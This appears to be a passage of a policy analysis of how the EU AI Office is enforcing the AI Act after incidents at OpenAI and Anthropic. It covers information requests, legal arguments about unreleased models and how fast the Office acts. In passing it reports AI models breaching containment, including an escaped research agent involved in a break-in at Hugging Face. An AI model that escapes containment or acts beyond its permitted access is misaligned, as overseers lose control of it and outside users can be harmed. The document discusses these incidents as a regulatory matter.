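On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier spoke of recalling models and said that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously raised recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. But Regnier announced no measure, and he did not mention stopping a model before its release in his reported remarks.

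Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Constantin writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient.

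The European Commission described its questions to the companies on 25 November, in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had asked about every instance in which a model breached containment, any effect on the EU, and any changes the companies had since made to their risk assessments and safety practices. Members of the scientific panel contributed some of the questions after a special meeting on 9 October, so the AI Office can evidently get help from its experts at short notice.

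Because the AI Office asked about every breach, its question covers models that a company never released, such as the research model involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. One of the three models in Anthropic's incidents was also an unreleased test model, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, an article on the technology site Paktechstan. The Office has not publicly stated that the Act's duties apply to unreleased models, and the companies' replies don't settle whether they do. Both companies sell other models in the EU, and a company can answer questions without conceding that it had to.

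Press reports mention two arguments for applying the Act to these incidents, with very different consequences for open weights. Faisal attributes the first to unnamed Commission officials. On this argument, the exclusion for research and testing stops protecting a company once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. That would not help the AI Office with the Lyon company, whose tests in April affect nobody outside its offices, unless something went wrong.

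*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the second argument from a Bloomberg report of 4 December. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission adopted that position and the courts accepted it, the duty to assess risks would apply before release, even if no model had escaped. A missing assessment could then support an urgent order. Legal experts doubt that the Act reaches this far, because both companies were running tests when the incidents happened.

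Bastians and Herbosch take a position between these extremes. They think OpenAI had to report this incident but that future ones may not be reportable. A developer therefore cannot safely assume that its unreleased models are outside the Act, and the AI Office may not hear about the next escape.

### The pace so far

According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December, but the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said on 4 December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would let the Commission work towards a fine but would apparently rule out an interim measure over the same breach.

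The AI Office gained its powers on 2 August. Its requests to the two companies became public 73 days later, and 51 days after that, it was still assessing the replies. At that pace, if the Lyon company notified the Commission on 4 January, the AI Office would question it around 18 March and still be reading its answers on 8 May. That would leave 24 days before the upload on 1 June, with no access decision made and no testing done.

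The comparison is a little unfair. The incidents had already happened, so the AI Office did not have to act before a release date, and in the meantime it could work on the information the companies had handed over voluntarily. It might move much faster with a deadline, but it has not yet shown that it can do so with these powers. The quick action against TikTok in 2024 came from Commission staff working under a different law with clearer duties.

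Preparations for testing were also at an early stage. On 23 November the scientific panel met to decide the scope of its initial work on evaluations and on several kinds of risk, including chemical and biological weapons. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office seeks expert input for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models. The term suggests that testers would work inside a developer's facilities, which would suit unreleased weights well. There is no public sign that the AI Office has formally evaluated any model under Article 92.

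### No known intervention in an open release

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the largest open release of the summer, six days before the new powers began, so the release did not test them. The K2-Horizon models followed in November, and nothing public suggests that the AI Office asked their developers to wait. The largest was probably below the notification threshold, so the AI Office may not have known it was coming.

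A few decisions from before August look like regulatory interventions, but the AI Office made none of them. Anthropic restricted Mythos voluntarily, the US government ordered two Anthropic models offline in June, and Meta used its licence to keep its multimodal Llama 4 models out of the EU.

The AI Office may have influenced a release privately. The European Commission says that since August 2025 the AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models and held technical discussions with them to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that postponed an upload or offered only hosted access after such a discussion would have little reason to announce why, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence about what informal contact achieves.

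The absence of public reports is stronger evidence that the Commission has not formally restricted or forbidden a release. Journalists learned of the first information requests within two days, and of possible proceedings before the Commission had decided to open them. A developer forced to withhold a model its customers expected would probably have to explain the delay to them and might well challenge the measure in court.
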